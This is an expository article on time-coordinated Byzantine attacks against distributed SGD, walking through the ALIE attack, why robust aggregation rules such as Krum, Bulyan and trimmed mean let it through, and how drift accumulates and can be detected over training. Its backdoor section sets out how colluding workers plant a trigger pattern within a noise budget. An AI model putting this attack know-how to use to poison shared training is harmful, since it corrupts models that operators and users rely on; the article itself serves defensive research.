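# Time-coordinated Byzantine attacks on distributed SGD

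## Distributed training, Byzantine workers and robust aggregation

Distributed stochastic gradient descent (distributed SGD) trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer, called a worker, uses some training examples to calculate how the model should change, and a central server combines the workers' results and updates the model. This makes large models practical to train, but it also lets every worker influence the model, and a worker that has a hardware fault or is controlled by an attacker can send the server anything. Such a worker is called Byzantine, a term that goes back to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on machines that fail in arbitrary ways. Since about 2017, researchers have proposed many methods for training despite Byzantine workers. Most of these methods replace the average of the workers' results with something closer to a median.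 They are least effective against attacks whose small effects at each training step add up to serious harm over thousands of steps.

### One step of training

A model with d adjustable parameters is a point x in d-dimensional space, and a loss function f(x) measures its average error on the training distribution. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, so training repeatedly moves x a small step in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient would require a pass through all the data, so in SGD a worker estimates it from a small random sample called a mini-batch.

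Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the synchronous version, which most of the later literature adopts. At step t the server sends the current model x_t to all n workers. Each honest worker i draws a mini-batch, computes the average gradient g_i of the loss on it, and sends that vector back. The server waits for all n messages (if one fails to arrive, it counts as the zero vector), combines them with an aggregation rule Agg, and updates the model:

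$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \,\mathrm{Agg}(g_1, \dots, g_n)$$

The learning rate η sets the length of the move. In ordinary training Agg is the mean.

Gradient noise is the random difference between g_i and the true gradient ∇f(x_t). It is usually assumed to have zero mean and bounded variance, E‖g_i − ∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ σ², so its standard deviation is at most σ. Averaging over a mini-batch of b independent examples makes the standard deviation √b times smaller than for a single example. Similarly, the mean of n honest messages has a standard deviation of at most σ/√n, which is a large part of the reason for using many workers.

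Larger batches would therefore shrink anything an attacker could hide in the noise, but they require much more computation. In *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018) calculate how much for convex (bowl-shaped) losses. A worker needs about 1/ε² examples per step for its average to lie within ε of the true gradient, and training takes at least 1/ε steps, so each worker computes about 1/ε³ gradients. Their own method uses one gradient per worker per step and needs at most about 1/ε² per worker. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is ten thousand gradients per worker instead of a million.

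### What a Byzantine worker may do

In practice, many Byzantine workers would be broken rather than malicious, because of a crash, a software bug or a stalled process. The theory treats both kinds alike and assumes the worst case. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "gold standard" among fault models, since an algorithm proven to work under arbitrary behaviour also works under every milder fault.

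The standard threat model lets a fraction δ of the n workers be Byzantine, with δ below one half. At one half or more, no algorithm can succeed in general, because the server would have no honest majority to rely on. Byzantine workers may collude, and their messages may depend on everything any worker has sent so far, including in the current step. Most papers also assume that the attacker is omniscient, meaning that it knows the aggregation rule and sees the honest gradients before choosing its own messages. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) specifies that its attacker is not omnipotent. The attacker acts only through the vectors that its own workers send, and cannot alter the server, impersonate an honest worker or delay anyone's messages.

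Papers differ on whether the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) lets the set of Byzantine workers change from one step to the next, while *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) keeps it fixed. This difference matters a great deal when the server tries to learn from a worker's past behavior.

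Plain averaging fails against a single Byzantine worker. Suppose the attacker wants the server's average to equal some vector U, and the other n − 1 messages sum to S. The attacker sends nU − S, and the average is (S + nU − S)/n = U. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same attack works against every weighted sum whose weights are all non-zero.

In a small example, five workers train a model with one parameter. Four are honest and send the gradients 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5, whose mean is 1.0. The attacker controls the fifth worker and wants the server's average to be U = −1, which would reverse the step. It therefore sends 5 × (−1) − 4 = −9, where 4 is the sum of the honest gradients. The server computes an average of −1 and moves the parameter up the slope by the same distance it should have moved down.

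### Robust aggregation rules

A −9 stands out among numbers near 1, and robust aggregation rules rely on this. Below, q = δn is the number of Byzantine workers, and g_{i,k} is the k-th coordinate of worker i's message.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each coordinate as a separate list of n numbers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of each list:

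$$[\mathrm{CM}]_k = \mathrm{median}(g_{1,k}, \dots, g_{n,k})$$

The trimmed mean sorts each list, drops the q largest and the q smallest values, and averages the rest. With g_{(j),k} for the j-th smallest value in the list,

$$[\mathrm{TM}]_k = \frac{1}{n-2q} \sum_{j=q+1}^{n-q} g_{(j),k}$$

The geometric median works on whole vectors. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages:

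$$\mathrm{GM} = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - g_i \rVert$$

In one dimension this is the ordinary median. In higher dimensions it has no closed formula, and servers approximate it by iteration.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns one of the messages it receives. An obvious way to choose would be to take the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two colluding workers can beat that. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of all the messages away from the honest ones, and the other sends that centre and wins. Krum therefore scores each message only against its n − q − 2 nearest neighbours, a set N_i, and picks the lowest score:

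$$\mathrm{Krum} = g_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

It requires n > 2q + 2.

Rules based on distance have a weakness in high dimensions, which El Mhamdi and colleagues identified. Two honest gradients disagree a little on every coordinate, and over d coordinates these small disagreements add up to a distance that grows like √d. If a model has a million parameters and honest workers typically differ by 0.01 on each, two honest vectors lie about 10 apart. A Byzantine vector that agrees with the honest mean everywhere except on one coordinate can be off by about 10 on that coordinate, a thousand times the normal disagreement, and still pass as a near neighbour. Their remedy, Bulyan, has two stages. It first runs a base rule such as Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen message each time, until it has selected n − 2q messages. Then, for each coordinate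 k, it averages the n − 4q selected values nearest to the median of the selection, a set M_k:

$$[\mathrm{Bulyan}]_k = \frac{1}{n-4q} \sum_{i \in M_k} g_{i,k}$$

This reduces the largest shift an attacker can cause in a single coordinate from order √d to order 1/√d. It requires n ≥ 4q + 3, so tolerating one Byzantine worker takes at least seven workers in total.

Bulyan therefore cannot run on the five numbers above, but the other rules can. The table gives their outputs for two choices of the fifth message, the −9 from before and a much milder 0.6. The honest mean is 1.0 in both cases.

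| Rule | Fifth message −9 | Fifth message 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.00 | 0.92 |
| Median (also the geometric median) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Krum, q = 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The robust rules protect against −9. Krum, for instance, scores each number by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, so 0.9 gets 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10, 1.0 gets 0.17, and −9 gets about 190.

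In the second column, the attacker copies the lowest honest message, 0.6. That value now has a neighbour at distance zero, so its score falls to 0.09 and Krum selects it. Of the four rules, plain averaging comes closest to the honest mean. This result depends on the numbers chosen and is not an argument for averaging, but the example shows that a message inside the honest range, which no server could fairly call an outlier, can do more damage than an extreme one.

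### What the rules guarantee in one step

Karimireddy and colleagues put the aim of such rules into a single inequality, their Definition C. Let the honest messages be independent, let ρ² bound the expected squared distance between any two of them, E‖g_i − g_j‖² ≤ ρ², and let ḡ be their mean. A rule is robust, with a constant c and up to a largest tolerable fraction δ_max, if for every δ ≤ δ_max its output ĝ satisfies

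$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g - \bar g \rVert^2 \le c\,\delta\rho^2$$

With iid data, two honest workers have independent noise, each with variance at most σ², so ρ² is at most 2σ². The server's error in one step is then at most 2cδσ², and quadrupling the batch size divides this bound by four.

In the five-number example, the average squared distance between two honest messages is 0.28 and δ = 0.2, so δρ² = 0.056. The median's squared error is 0.01. Krum's, in the second column, is 0.16, nearly three times δρ². These numbers give a sense of the scale, but one draw cannot test a statement about expectations.

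The bound is zero when there are no Byzantine workers. It is also zero when the honest workers all agree, since the server can then use the majority's answer. If n grows and the Byzantine fraction stays the same, the noise in the honest mean falls, but the bound does not shrink. Karimireddy and colleagues adapted a classical result from robust statistics to show that this is unavoidable, because for some sets of messages, every rule has an expected squared error of at least δρ². Even the best possible one-step rule therefore lets the attacker shift the result by a small amount that scales with the noise.

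Some of the rules defined above do not meet this standard on their own. At δ = 0 the inequality requires the exact mean, which a median does not generally return. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, n is odd and every honest message is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median, Krum and Bulyan all return +1 or −1, however many workers there are and even with no attacker. Averaging before filtering fixes this. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, shuffle the messages into small groups, average within each group, and apply the rule to the averages. They proved that Krum (for δ below one quarter) and the geometric median (for δ below one half) then achieve an error of order δρ². Their bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor of d.

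Used on its own, the trimmed mean does better. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a closely related criterion, which compares the squared error with the variance of the honest messages and must hold for every input, not only on average. Under this criterion, the trimmed mean's error coefficient falls towards zero with the share of Byzantine workers, roughly as q/(n − 2q). The paper's coefficients for Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median level off at a constant above zero. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a tighter analysis could not remove Krum's constant. With 50 workers of whom 5 are Byzantine, no rule can have a coefficient below 0.125, and Krum's is at least 1.14. The bound cδρ² is therefore best read as what a well-designed rule attains, in some cases only after a round of averaging.

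### Identical data and shifts across steps

Robust aggregation should work best when the data are iid, meaning that every honest worker draws its examples independently from the same distribution. Every honest message then has the same expected value, the true gradient. Honest workers disagree only because of noise, which changes at random from step to step and shrinks as the batch size grows.

When workers hold different data, some of the disagreement among honest workers is systematic. An honest worker that has only images of one rare digit will send gradients that look wrong beside the others' at every step, and a larger batch will not change that. Allouah and colleagues explain that this limits the accuracy any algorithm can guarantee. If G² bounds the average squared deviation of the honest workers' exact gradients from their mean, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient of the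 honest loss below order (q/n)G². When the honest workers share one loss function, G is zero and this lower bound vanishes.

In the 2020 bucketing paper's experiments on recognising handwritten digits, five of 25 workers were Byzantine, and they attacked only by copying one honest worker's messages. With iid data, Krum reached 90.4% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median 90.8%, because copying an honest worker achieves little when all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution. When the honest workers held different data, accuracy under the same attack fell to 37.3% for Krum and 64.3% for the median.

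Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that a good robust rule was not enough to secure training on iid data. Their attack used small, consistent changes to defeat the defences of the time. They observed that those defences all treated each step separately.

In a time-coordinated (also called "time-coupled") attack, Byzantine workers send messages that look like ordinary noisy gradients at each step but consistently push the model in the same direction. Honest noise changes direction randomly from step to step and largely cancels, whereas the attacker's small shifts add up. Can a server stop such an attack even when all honest workers draw from the same distribution? If so, what must it remember about each worker, or compute a second time?

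## The 2019 attack that hides within the gradient noise

*A Little Is Enough*, by Baruch and colleagues, introduced an attack that later papers call ALIE, after the title. It shifts every coordinate by a fixed number of standard deviations. When honest gradients differ a lot, this shift stays within their spread and can still ruin the model. The same message works against trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, so the attacker doesn't need to know which aggregation rule the server uses.

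### How the attacker builds its message

At each step the attacker's q workers first compute gradients honestly on their own data. For each coordinate k, the attacker takes the mean μ_k and the standard deviation σ_k of these q values and picks a number z. All q workers then send the same vector v, with

$$v_k = \mu_k - z\,\sigma_k$$

In the first version of the paper, a preprint from February 2019, workers return updated parameters instead of gradients, and the attacker adds zσ_k. If each worker takes one SGD step from the server's model, this is equivalent, up to the factor η, to subtracting zσ_k from the gradients, because the server subtracts gradients. The attacker can use either sign, as long as it stays the same throughout. Since σ_k is never negative, the shift in each coordinate then points the same way at every step, which makes the attack time-coordinated.

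Suppose that in one coordinate the honest gradients follow a normal distribution with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.40. With z = 1, the attacker sends −0.30. About 16% of honest workers would send a lower value, so −0.30 does not stand out, but it has the wrong sign. If the server adopted it, the parameter would move three times as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

The attacker in this scheme is not omniscient and sees only the data and gradients of the workers it controls. This is enough when the data are iid, a condition that also helps the server. The corrupted workers' own gradients are then a random sample from the same distribution as the honest workers' gradients, so the attacker can use their mean and standard deviation to estimate those of all workers.

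The estimates are rough when the attacker has few workers. The standard error of the estimated mean is about 0.20σ_k with 24 corrupted workers and about 0.29σ_k with 12. The preprint requires only that the attacker control a "representative" portion of the workers. When Baruch and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer asked what portion would count as representative. The reviewer also asked whether the attacker in the experiments had seen the honest gradients, since the submission did not specify this and the claim of a non-omniscient attack depended on it. The preprint's algorithm takes only the corrupted workers' parameters as input.

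Later papers often give the attacker more information. In federated learning, for example, where the workers are devices or institutions that keep their own data, *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) and *FedSECA* (2024) both define ALIE with the mean and standard deviation of the honest workers' updates. An attacker that knows those exact values is omniscient, so this test is somewhat harder on the defence than the original attack.

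### How large the shift can be

Trimmed mean and the second stage of Bulyan both keep values near the median, so the attacker wants its own value to be the median. Its q identical messages fall short of a majority by

$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - q$$

The attacker therefore needs s honest workers whose values happen to lie even further out than its own. It does nothing to these workers and relies on their noise. The largest usable shift, z_max, is the one at which the attacker can still expect s honest values beyond it. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Baruch and colleagues set the limit in the preprint at

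$$\Phi(z_{\max}) = \frac{n-s}{n}$$

The paper's example has 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine. A majority is 26, so s = 2. The fraction is 48/50 = 0.96, and a table of the normal distribution gives z_max = 1.75.

This formula contains a slip. It treats all n workers as draws from the normal distribution, but q of them belong to the attacker and sit exactly at its chosen value. The s outlying values must come from the n − q honest workers, which gives

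$$\Phi(z_{\max}) = \frac{n-q-s}{n-q}$$

A NeurIPS reviewer wrote the condition this way, and later papers quote this form. In the same example, the fraction is 24/26 = 0.923, and z_max falls to about 1.43.

The correction changes the chance that enough honest values lie beyond the attacker's. At z = 1.75, 26 honest workers produce on average one value beyond the attacker's, and the chance of at least two is about 28%. At z = 1.43, the average is two and the chance is about 60%. The preprint's statement that there will be enough such values "with high probability" is too strong under either formula. However, the attack loses little when there are fewer than two, because with 24 of 50 messages on one side, the median still falls among the most extreme honest values.

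An attacker with fewer workers has much less room:

| Workers n | Byzantine q | Honest values needed, s | z_max, preprint formula | z_max, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 51 | 10 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 5 | 21 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

With 51 workers, the corrected z_max exceeds 1 only if at least 22 are Byzantine. The two middle rows are the settings of the paper's main experiments on preventing convergence, which used z = 1.5 with 12 Byzantine workers and z = 1 with 10. Both values of z are far above z_max. The preprint presents 1.5 as a cautious choice that leaves room for errors in estimating μ_k and σ_k, but it is cautious relative to 1.75, which is the value for the example with 24 Byzantine workers.

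The corrected z_max is roughly the furthest that q workers can move a median, whatever they send. For example, 12 Byzantine workers out of 51 can typically shift it by about 0.36σ_k. Rules that average several values or pick a whole vector have other limits, and an attacker can do more harm against them with a z above z_max.

Later work mostly treats z as a setting to tune. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* gives its range as 0 to 1. *FedSECA* reports that the value computed from the number of workers was ineffective in its setting, where the workers are a few institutions. It instead uses a value of about 1, chosen for the damage it did to an undefended server. Results for "ALIE" in different papers may therefore come from attacks of quite different strength.

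### Why trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan let it through

Baruch and colleagues tested a version of trimmed mean that averages, in each coordinate, the n − 2q values nearest to the median. Bulyan uses the same step on a smaller set. With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, this trimmed mean averages only two values. If the attacker's value v_k is the median, both values equal v_k, and the server adopts it exactly.

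With fewer Byzantine workers, the output is a mixture of honest and Byzantine values. Suppose 10 of 51 workers send μ_k − σ_k and the honest values are normally distributed. The ten messages pull the median about 0.3σ_k towards themselves, so they are among the 31 values nearest to it. The rule keeps them and discards about 20 honest values, roughly two thirds of them from the opposite side, where they would have balanced the attack. The result is off by about 0.5σ_k, whereas a plain average of the same 51 messages would be off by (10/51)σ_k, or about 0.2σ_k.

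The attacker has an advantage against Krum because its vector contains no noise. Let S be the sum of σ_k² over all coordinates. Two honest gradients both contain noise, so the expected squared distance between them is 2S. If the attacker knows the mean accurately, the expected squared distance from its vector to an honest gradient is (1 + z²)S. When z is below 1, the malicious vector is therefore closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another. Even the best honest worker has some coordinates far from the mean, as Baruch and colleagues point out, while the malicious vector is only slightly wrong in every coordinate.

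Sending identical copies of the malicious vector further helps the attacker against Krum. With 51 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, Krum scores each message by summing its squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours, then selects the message with the lowest score. At z = 1, an honest message scores about 39 × 2S = 78S. A Byzantine message has nine neighbours at distance zero, so it scores only 30 × 2S = 60S and is selected. According to the preprint, a single worker sending the malicious vector is enough because Krum returns only one message, although the attacker still needs a few more workers to estimate the mean and standard deviation.

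Bulyan combines the two weaknesses. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, its first stage selects 27 messages. Because Krum favours the malicious vector, these may include all 12 copies, which would raise the Byzantine share from 24% to 44% (the preprint gives up to 48%). A majority of 27 is 14, so the attacker would then need only two of the 15 selected honest workers to send values beyond its own. If those 15 were a random sample of the honest workers, the corrected z_max would rise from 0.36 to about 1.1. The second stage averages the three values around the median, and when the attacker's value is the median, all three are the attacker's.

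### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The preprint's experiments used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. The MNIST network had one hidden layer of 100 units and almost 80,000 parameters, and trained for 150 passes over the data. The CIFAR-10 network was a seven-layer convolutional network with about a million parameters, trained for 400 passes. Baruch and colleagues took both designs from the paper that introduced Bulyan. Without an attack, the MNIST network reached 96.1% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 network reached 59.6%, which was low for that dataset even in 2019.

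The experiments used 51 workers. In the standard set-up, 12 were Byzantine, the most that Bulyan tolerates out of 51. The server tested the model after every round and kept the best version, so the reported accuracies are the highest each run reached, even if the model collapsed late in training.

One experiment measured how much harm the shift does by itself. All 51 workers applied it and the server took a plain average, so every update was off by exactly z standard deviations:

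| Shift z | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy (%) | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

Random guessing would score 10%. A shift of half a standard deviation, too small to notice in a single message, cut the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by more than half. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how much the workers' gradients vary. On an easy task like MNIST, the gradients soon point in similar directions and σ_k is small. On a harder task they vary more, so the attacker can make a larger shift without being noticed. The shift reverses a coordinate's update whenever it opposes the mean gradient and zσ_k is larger than |μ_k|, so the strength of the attack depends on the size of the noise relative to the gradient.

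The comparison of defences on CIFAR-10 made 20% of the workers Byzantine and set z = 1. The preprint gives the results as drops of 28% to 66% from a baseline of 59.6%, so these have to be relative drops. The right-hand column converts them:

| Rule | Reported drop | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
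| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Krum's 20% is almost the same as the 20.9% in the previous table, where every worker applied a shift of z = 1. The two results would be this close if Krum picked the malicious vector at nearly every step.

The ranking was the same on MNIST, with 12 Byzantine workers and z = 1.5. Krum was worst, then Bulyan, then trimmed mean, and plain averaging was best. Averaging diluted the attack to 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.36 standard deviations. The arithmetic for normal noise explains this ranking less well than the CIFAR-10 one. At z = 1.5 the Byzantine values fall at the edge of what trimmed mean keeps, and an honest message has a slightly lower expected Krum score than a Byzantine one (74S against 84.5S), so Krum should tend to select the honest message. The preprint nevertheless reports that Krum selected the malicious parameters, so the real gradients, or the attacker's estimates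 from them, must have departed from the normal-noise model.

Krum was also vulnerable to very small groups of Byzantine workers. With 5% of the workers Byzantine and z = 1, the CIFAR-10 model lost 33% of its accuracy. The same calculation predicts a narrow win for the attacker here, since with three Byzantine workers out of 51, the malicious vector scores 88S and an honest one 92S. Against the defences in general, having 10% of the workers Byzantine was enough to cause what the preprint calls a major degradation.

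Plain averaging is still not a sensible defence, since a single Byzantine worker can set the average to any value. The preprint also suggests a hybrid attack in which one Byzantine worker sends a huge vector while the others carry out ALIE. The huge vector destroys a plain average, and robust rules that discard it still face the ALIE vectors. Of the robust rules, Baruch and colleagues recommend trimmed mean.

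These 2019 results come from small networks with a single arrangement of workers. A NeurIPS reviewer found them "far away from enough to validate an attack empirically". The conference version also covers CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Its abstract reports that fewer than 25% of the workers could cut accuracy by 50% on all three datasets. Other researchers soon adopted the attack as a standard test. In the conference version of their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues still counted it among the state-of-the-art attacks for iid data.

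### Planting a backdoor

An attack that ruins accuracy is easy to notice, and the server can respond, for example by leaving out groups of workers and checking what changes. A backdoor is harder to spot because the trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer on one particular image, or on any image that contains a certain pattern.

For this purpose Baruch and colleagues treat the range μ_k ± zσ_k as a budget. At each step the attacker estimates the mean μ_k of the parameters that honest workers will return. Starting from those values, it trains the model for a few rounds on examples with the labels it wants, using the loss

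$$\text{Loss} = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\Delta}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the backdoor examples. The second keeps the new parameters p′_k close to the old ones p_k, measured in units of the permitted shift:

$$\ell_{\Delta} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \left( \frac{p'_k - p_k}{\max(z\sigma_k,\ 10^{-5})} \right)^2$$

A coordinate that stays within its budget adds less than 1 to this sum, and one that exceeds it adds a rapidly growing penalty. The floor of 10⁻⁵ avoids division by a number close to zero. After training, the attacker clips any coordinate still outside μ_k ± zσ_k to the nearest edge of that range, and all its workers send the result. The weight α should be the smallest that still produces the backdoor, because a larger one moves the parameters further and makes rejection more likely.

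The backdoor experiments again had 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, with α and z both set to 0.2. This z is below z_max under either formula, so these experiments stay within the range the paper derives, unlike the main experiments on preventing convergence.

In one version, the attacker picked a single training image and tried to make the model classify it as the next class. The model did so more than 95% of the time during training. On MNIST, overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point under every rule. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 57.9% with trimmed mean, 54.4% with Krum and 54.2% with Bulyan.

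The other version used a pattern, a square of 5 × 5 pixels in the upper-left corner set to full brightness. In each round the attacker added the square to 1,000 random images and labelled them all as class 0. Baruch and colleagues then tested the finished model on different images with the same square. In the table, "ordinary" is the percentage of normal images that the model classified correctly, and "backdoor" is the percentage of images with the square that it assigned to class 0.

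| Rule | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, backdoor | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1 | – | 59.6 | – |
| Plain averaging | 96.0 | 36.9 | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 100.0 | 52.5 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 99.9 | 51.9 | 84.3 |

On MNIST the backdoor worked almost perfectly under all three robust rules and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10 the models lost between 4 and 8 points, although the preprint's abstract claims the same lack of harm there. Baruch and colleagues argue that the operator of a server training on a new task would not know what accuracy to expect and so would not be suspicious. That is reasonable for a new task, but anyone with a clean run for comparison would notice an eight-point drop.

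Plain averaging again did best, because it diluted the malicious parameters with those of the 39 honest workers. On CIFAR-10 it showed no sign of a backdoor, since the backdoor's 7.3% success rate is below the 10% expected from random guessing. This protection depends on the attacker keeping its perturbation small. In another MNIST experiment, with z = 1 and α = 0.5, the model trained by plain averaging assigned every marked image to class 0 and still classified 95.6% of ordinary images correctly.

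### The reviewers' objection

One NeurIPS reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the paper's message was a tautology, because the defences' proofs rest on assumptions and it is not much of a discovery that the defences fail when those assumptions do. The reviewer wanted a thorough analysis of what was wrong with the assumptions and found too little of it in the submission. The summary of the review discussion was milder. It described the attack as strong and useful, but noted that some of the methods Baruch and colleagues attacked may still be robust in their original setting, and asked for a clearer threat model.

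The objection is correct about the theorems, and ALIE refutes none of them. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) explains that these defences all assume the variance among honest gradients stays below some multiple of their average norm. If that bound is strict enough, a shift hidden in the noise is too small to reverse the gradient. ALIE does its damage when the noise is large relative to the gradient.

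However, only experiments can show whether the noise is that large in real training. Baruch and colleagues found that the variance was high enough for their attack even on MNIST, one of the easiest datasets in common use. If the assumption fails there, a server training a larger model on harder data has little reason to rely on it. It is also likely to fail late in training on almost any task, because the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum, while the noise from mini-batches usually does not.

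The experiments also showed that Krum, Bulyan and trimmed mean all did worse than plain averaging, because they discarded honest messages and kept malicious ones. This would have been hard to guess from the theorems, because the failure of an assumption removes a defence's guarantee but does not imply that the defence is worse than none.

A second reviewer raised a more serious problem with the paper's wording. The submission claimed that all existing defences shared the assumption it attacked, but the reviewer cited DRACO, a 2018 method that needs no assumption about what the attacker sends. In DRACO, several workers compute the same gradients so that the server can compare them. The preprint's statement that all existing defences treat each round separately was also too broad, because a method that Alistarh and colleagues published in 2018 judges workers by their past gradients as well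 as their current ones. Neither method was among the defences that ALIE defeated in the experiments.

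## How small shifts add up over training

At any one step, ALIE's shift is about the size of the noise in an ordinary gradient. Over many steps, the accumulated shift becomes larger than the accumulated noise.

### Noise grows with √T, a constant shift with T

Take a single coordinate, and let ξ_t be the noise in one worker's gradient at step t, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise at different steps is independent, so the variances add up:

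$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t\Big) = T\sigma^2$$

If the noise is uncorrelated across steps and has standard deviation σ at each step, its sum over T steps has standard deviation σ√T. A constant shift b per step adds up to bT, so its ratio to the noise's standard deviation grows in proportion to √T.

Suppose 12 of 50 workers are Byzantine, each sends a value one σ below the mean, and the server takes a plain average. The attack then shifts the average by (12/50)σ = 0.24σ per step. If the attacker estimates the mean from its own 12 gradients, as in the original attack, the result is as noisy as an average over 50 honest workers, with a standard deviation of σ/√50, or about 0.14σ.

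| Steps T | Total shift | Typical total noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24σ | 0.14σ | 1.7 |
| 100 | 24σ | 1.4σ | 17 |
| 10,000 | 2,400σ | 14σ | 170 |

The model moves by the learning rate η times these totals. After 100 steps, the attacker has pushed the parameter by 24ησ, while noise has typically moved it by 1.4ησ in either direction.

The shift is larger than the noise in the average even at the first step, but the server cannot detect the shift because it doesn't have the true gradient. It can only compare the workers' messages with one another, and a single message contains about seven times as much noise as the average.

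### How long a worker takes to stand out

The server could also keep a separate running sum for each worker. Suppose a Byzantine worker's messages contain ordinary noise plus a shift of zσ. After T steps its sum is off by about zσT, whereas an honest worker's sum is typically off by σ√T. The Byzantine worker stands out by k standard deviations once zσT ≥ kσ√T, which means

$$T \ge \left(\frac{k}{z}\right)^2$$

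With z = 0.3 and k = 5, this takes about 280 steps. It takes only 25 with z = 1, but about 3,900 with z = 0.08, the corrected z_max for 5 Byzantine workers out of 50. Five standard deviations is a strict threshold, but a server that checks many workers at every step needs one to avoid flagging honest workers.

The formula also applies only if the server has the true gradient. If the server instead compares each worker's gradient with the average of all 50, the measured gap shrinks to 0.76zσ per step, because the attack moves that average by 0.24 of the shift. The wait for detection at z = 0.3 then grows to about 480 steps.

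A weaker shift can do more damage before the server notices it. Under plain averaging, the total push up to the moment of detection is

$$\delta z\sigma \left(\frac{k}{z}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta k^2 \sigma}{z}$$

With δ = 0.24 and k = 5, that is 6σ at z = 1 and 20σ at z = 0.3, provided the loss is flat enough not to push the parameter back in the meantime.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues observed both growth rates while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten workers. They summed each worker's gradients and measured how far each sum lay from a median sum. One Byzantine worker behaved honestly for the first half of a pass over the data and then began an ALIE attack with z = 0.3. Its distance from the median grew roughly like √t while it behaved honestly, as an honest worker's did, and linearly once the attack began.

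Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, measured how long a similar method takes to detect an attacker. Five workers trained a model to recognise indoor fires, and one of them sent only (1 − α) times its true gradient. The server removed this worker after 28 rounds at α = 0.3, about 17 at α = 0.5 and 10 at α = 0.8.

These times are proportional to 1/α, not 1/α², since α multiplied by the number of rounds is always about 8. This is probably because the server used a fixed threshold, which a steadily growing deviation reaches in a time proportional to 1/α. The formula (k/z)² applies to a threshold that rises with √T to allow for accumulating noise.

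At α = 0.2 or below, the server never removed the worker. Argyrou and colleagues say this is because the drift was indistinguishable from honest variation. The server's records may also have been too short, since the longer of its two running sums covered only 30 rounds, and at the same rate α = 0.2 would have needed about 40. The attack did little harm at that strength, as accuracy averaged over the two classes was within 0.001 of the baseline.

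### A constant bias leaves a lasting error

The total displacement of the model cannot usually keep growing like T, because the true gradient begins to push back. The simplest case is a model with one parameter and the loss f(x) = μx²/2. Here μ is the curvature of the loss, and has nothing to do with the mean μ_k in ALIE. The minimum is at x = 0 and the gradient is μx. If the attack adds a constant bias b to the server's gradient, the update becomes

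$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(\mu x_t + b)$$

The parameter comes to rest where the true gradient exactly offsets the bias:

$$x_{\text{rest}} = -\frac{b}{\mu}, \qquad f(x_{\text{rest}}) = \frac{b^2}{2\mu}$$

A smaller learning rate does not change this point. Rearranging the update shows that the distance to x_rest shrinks by a factor of 1 − ημ at each step:

$$x_{t+1} + \frac{b}{\mu} = (1-\eta\mu)\left(x_t + \frac{b}{\mu}\right)$$

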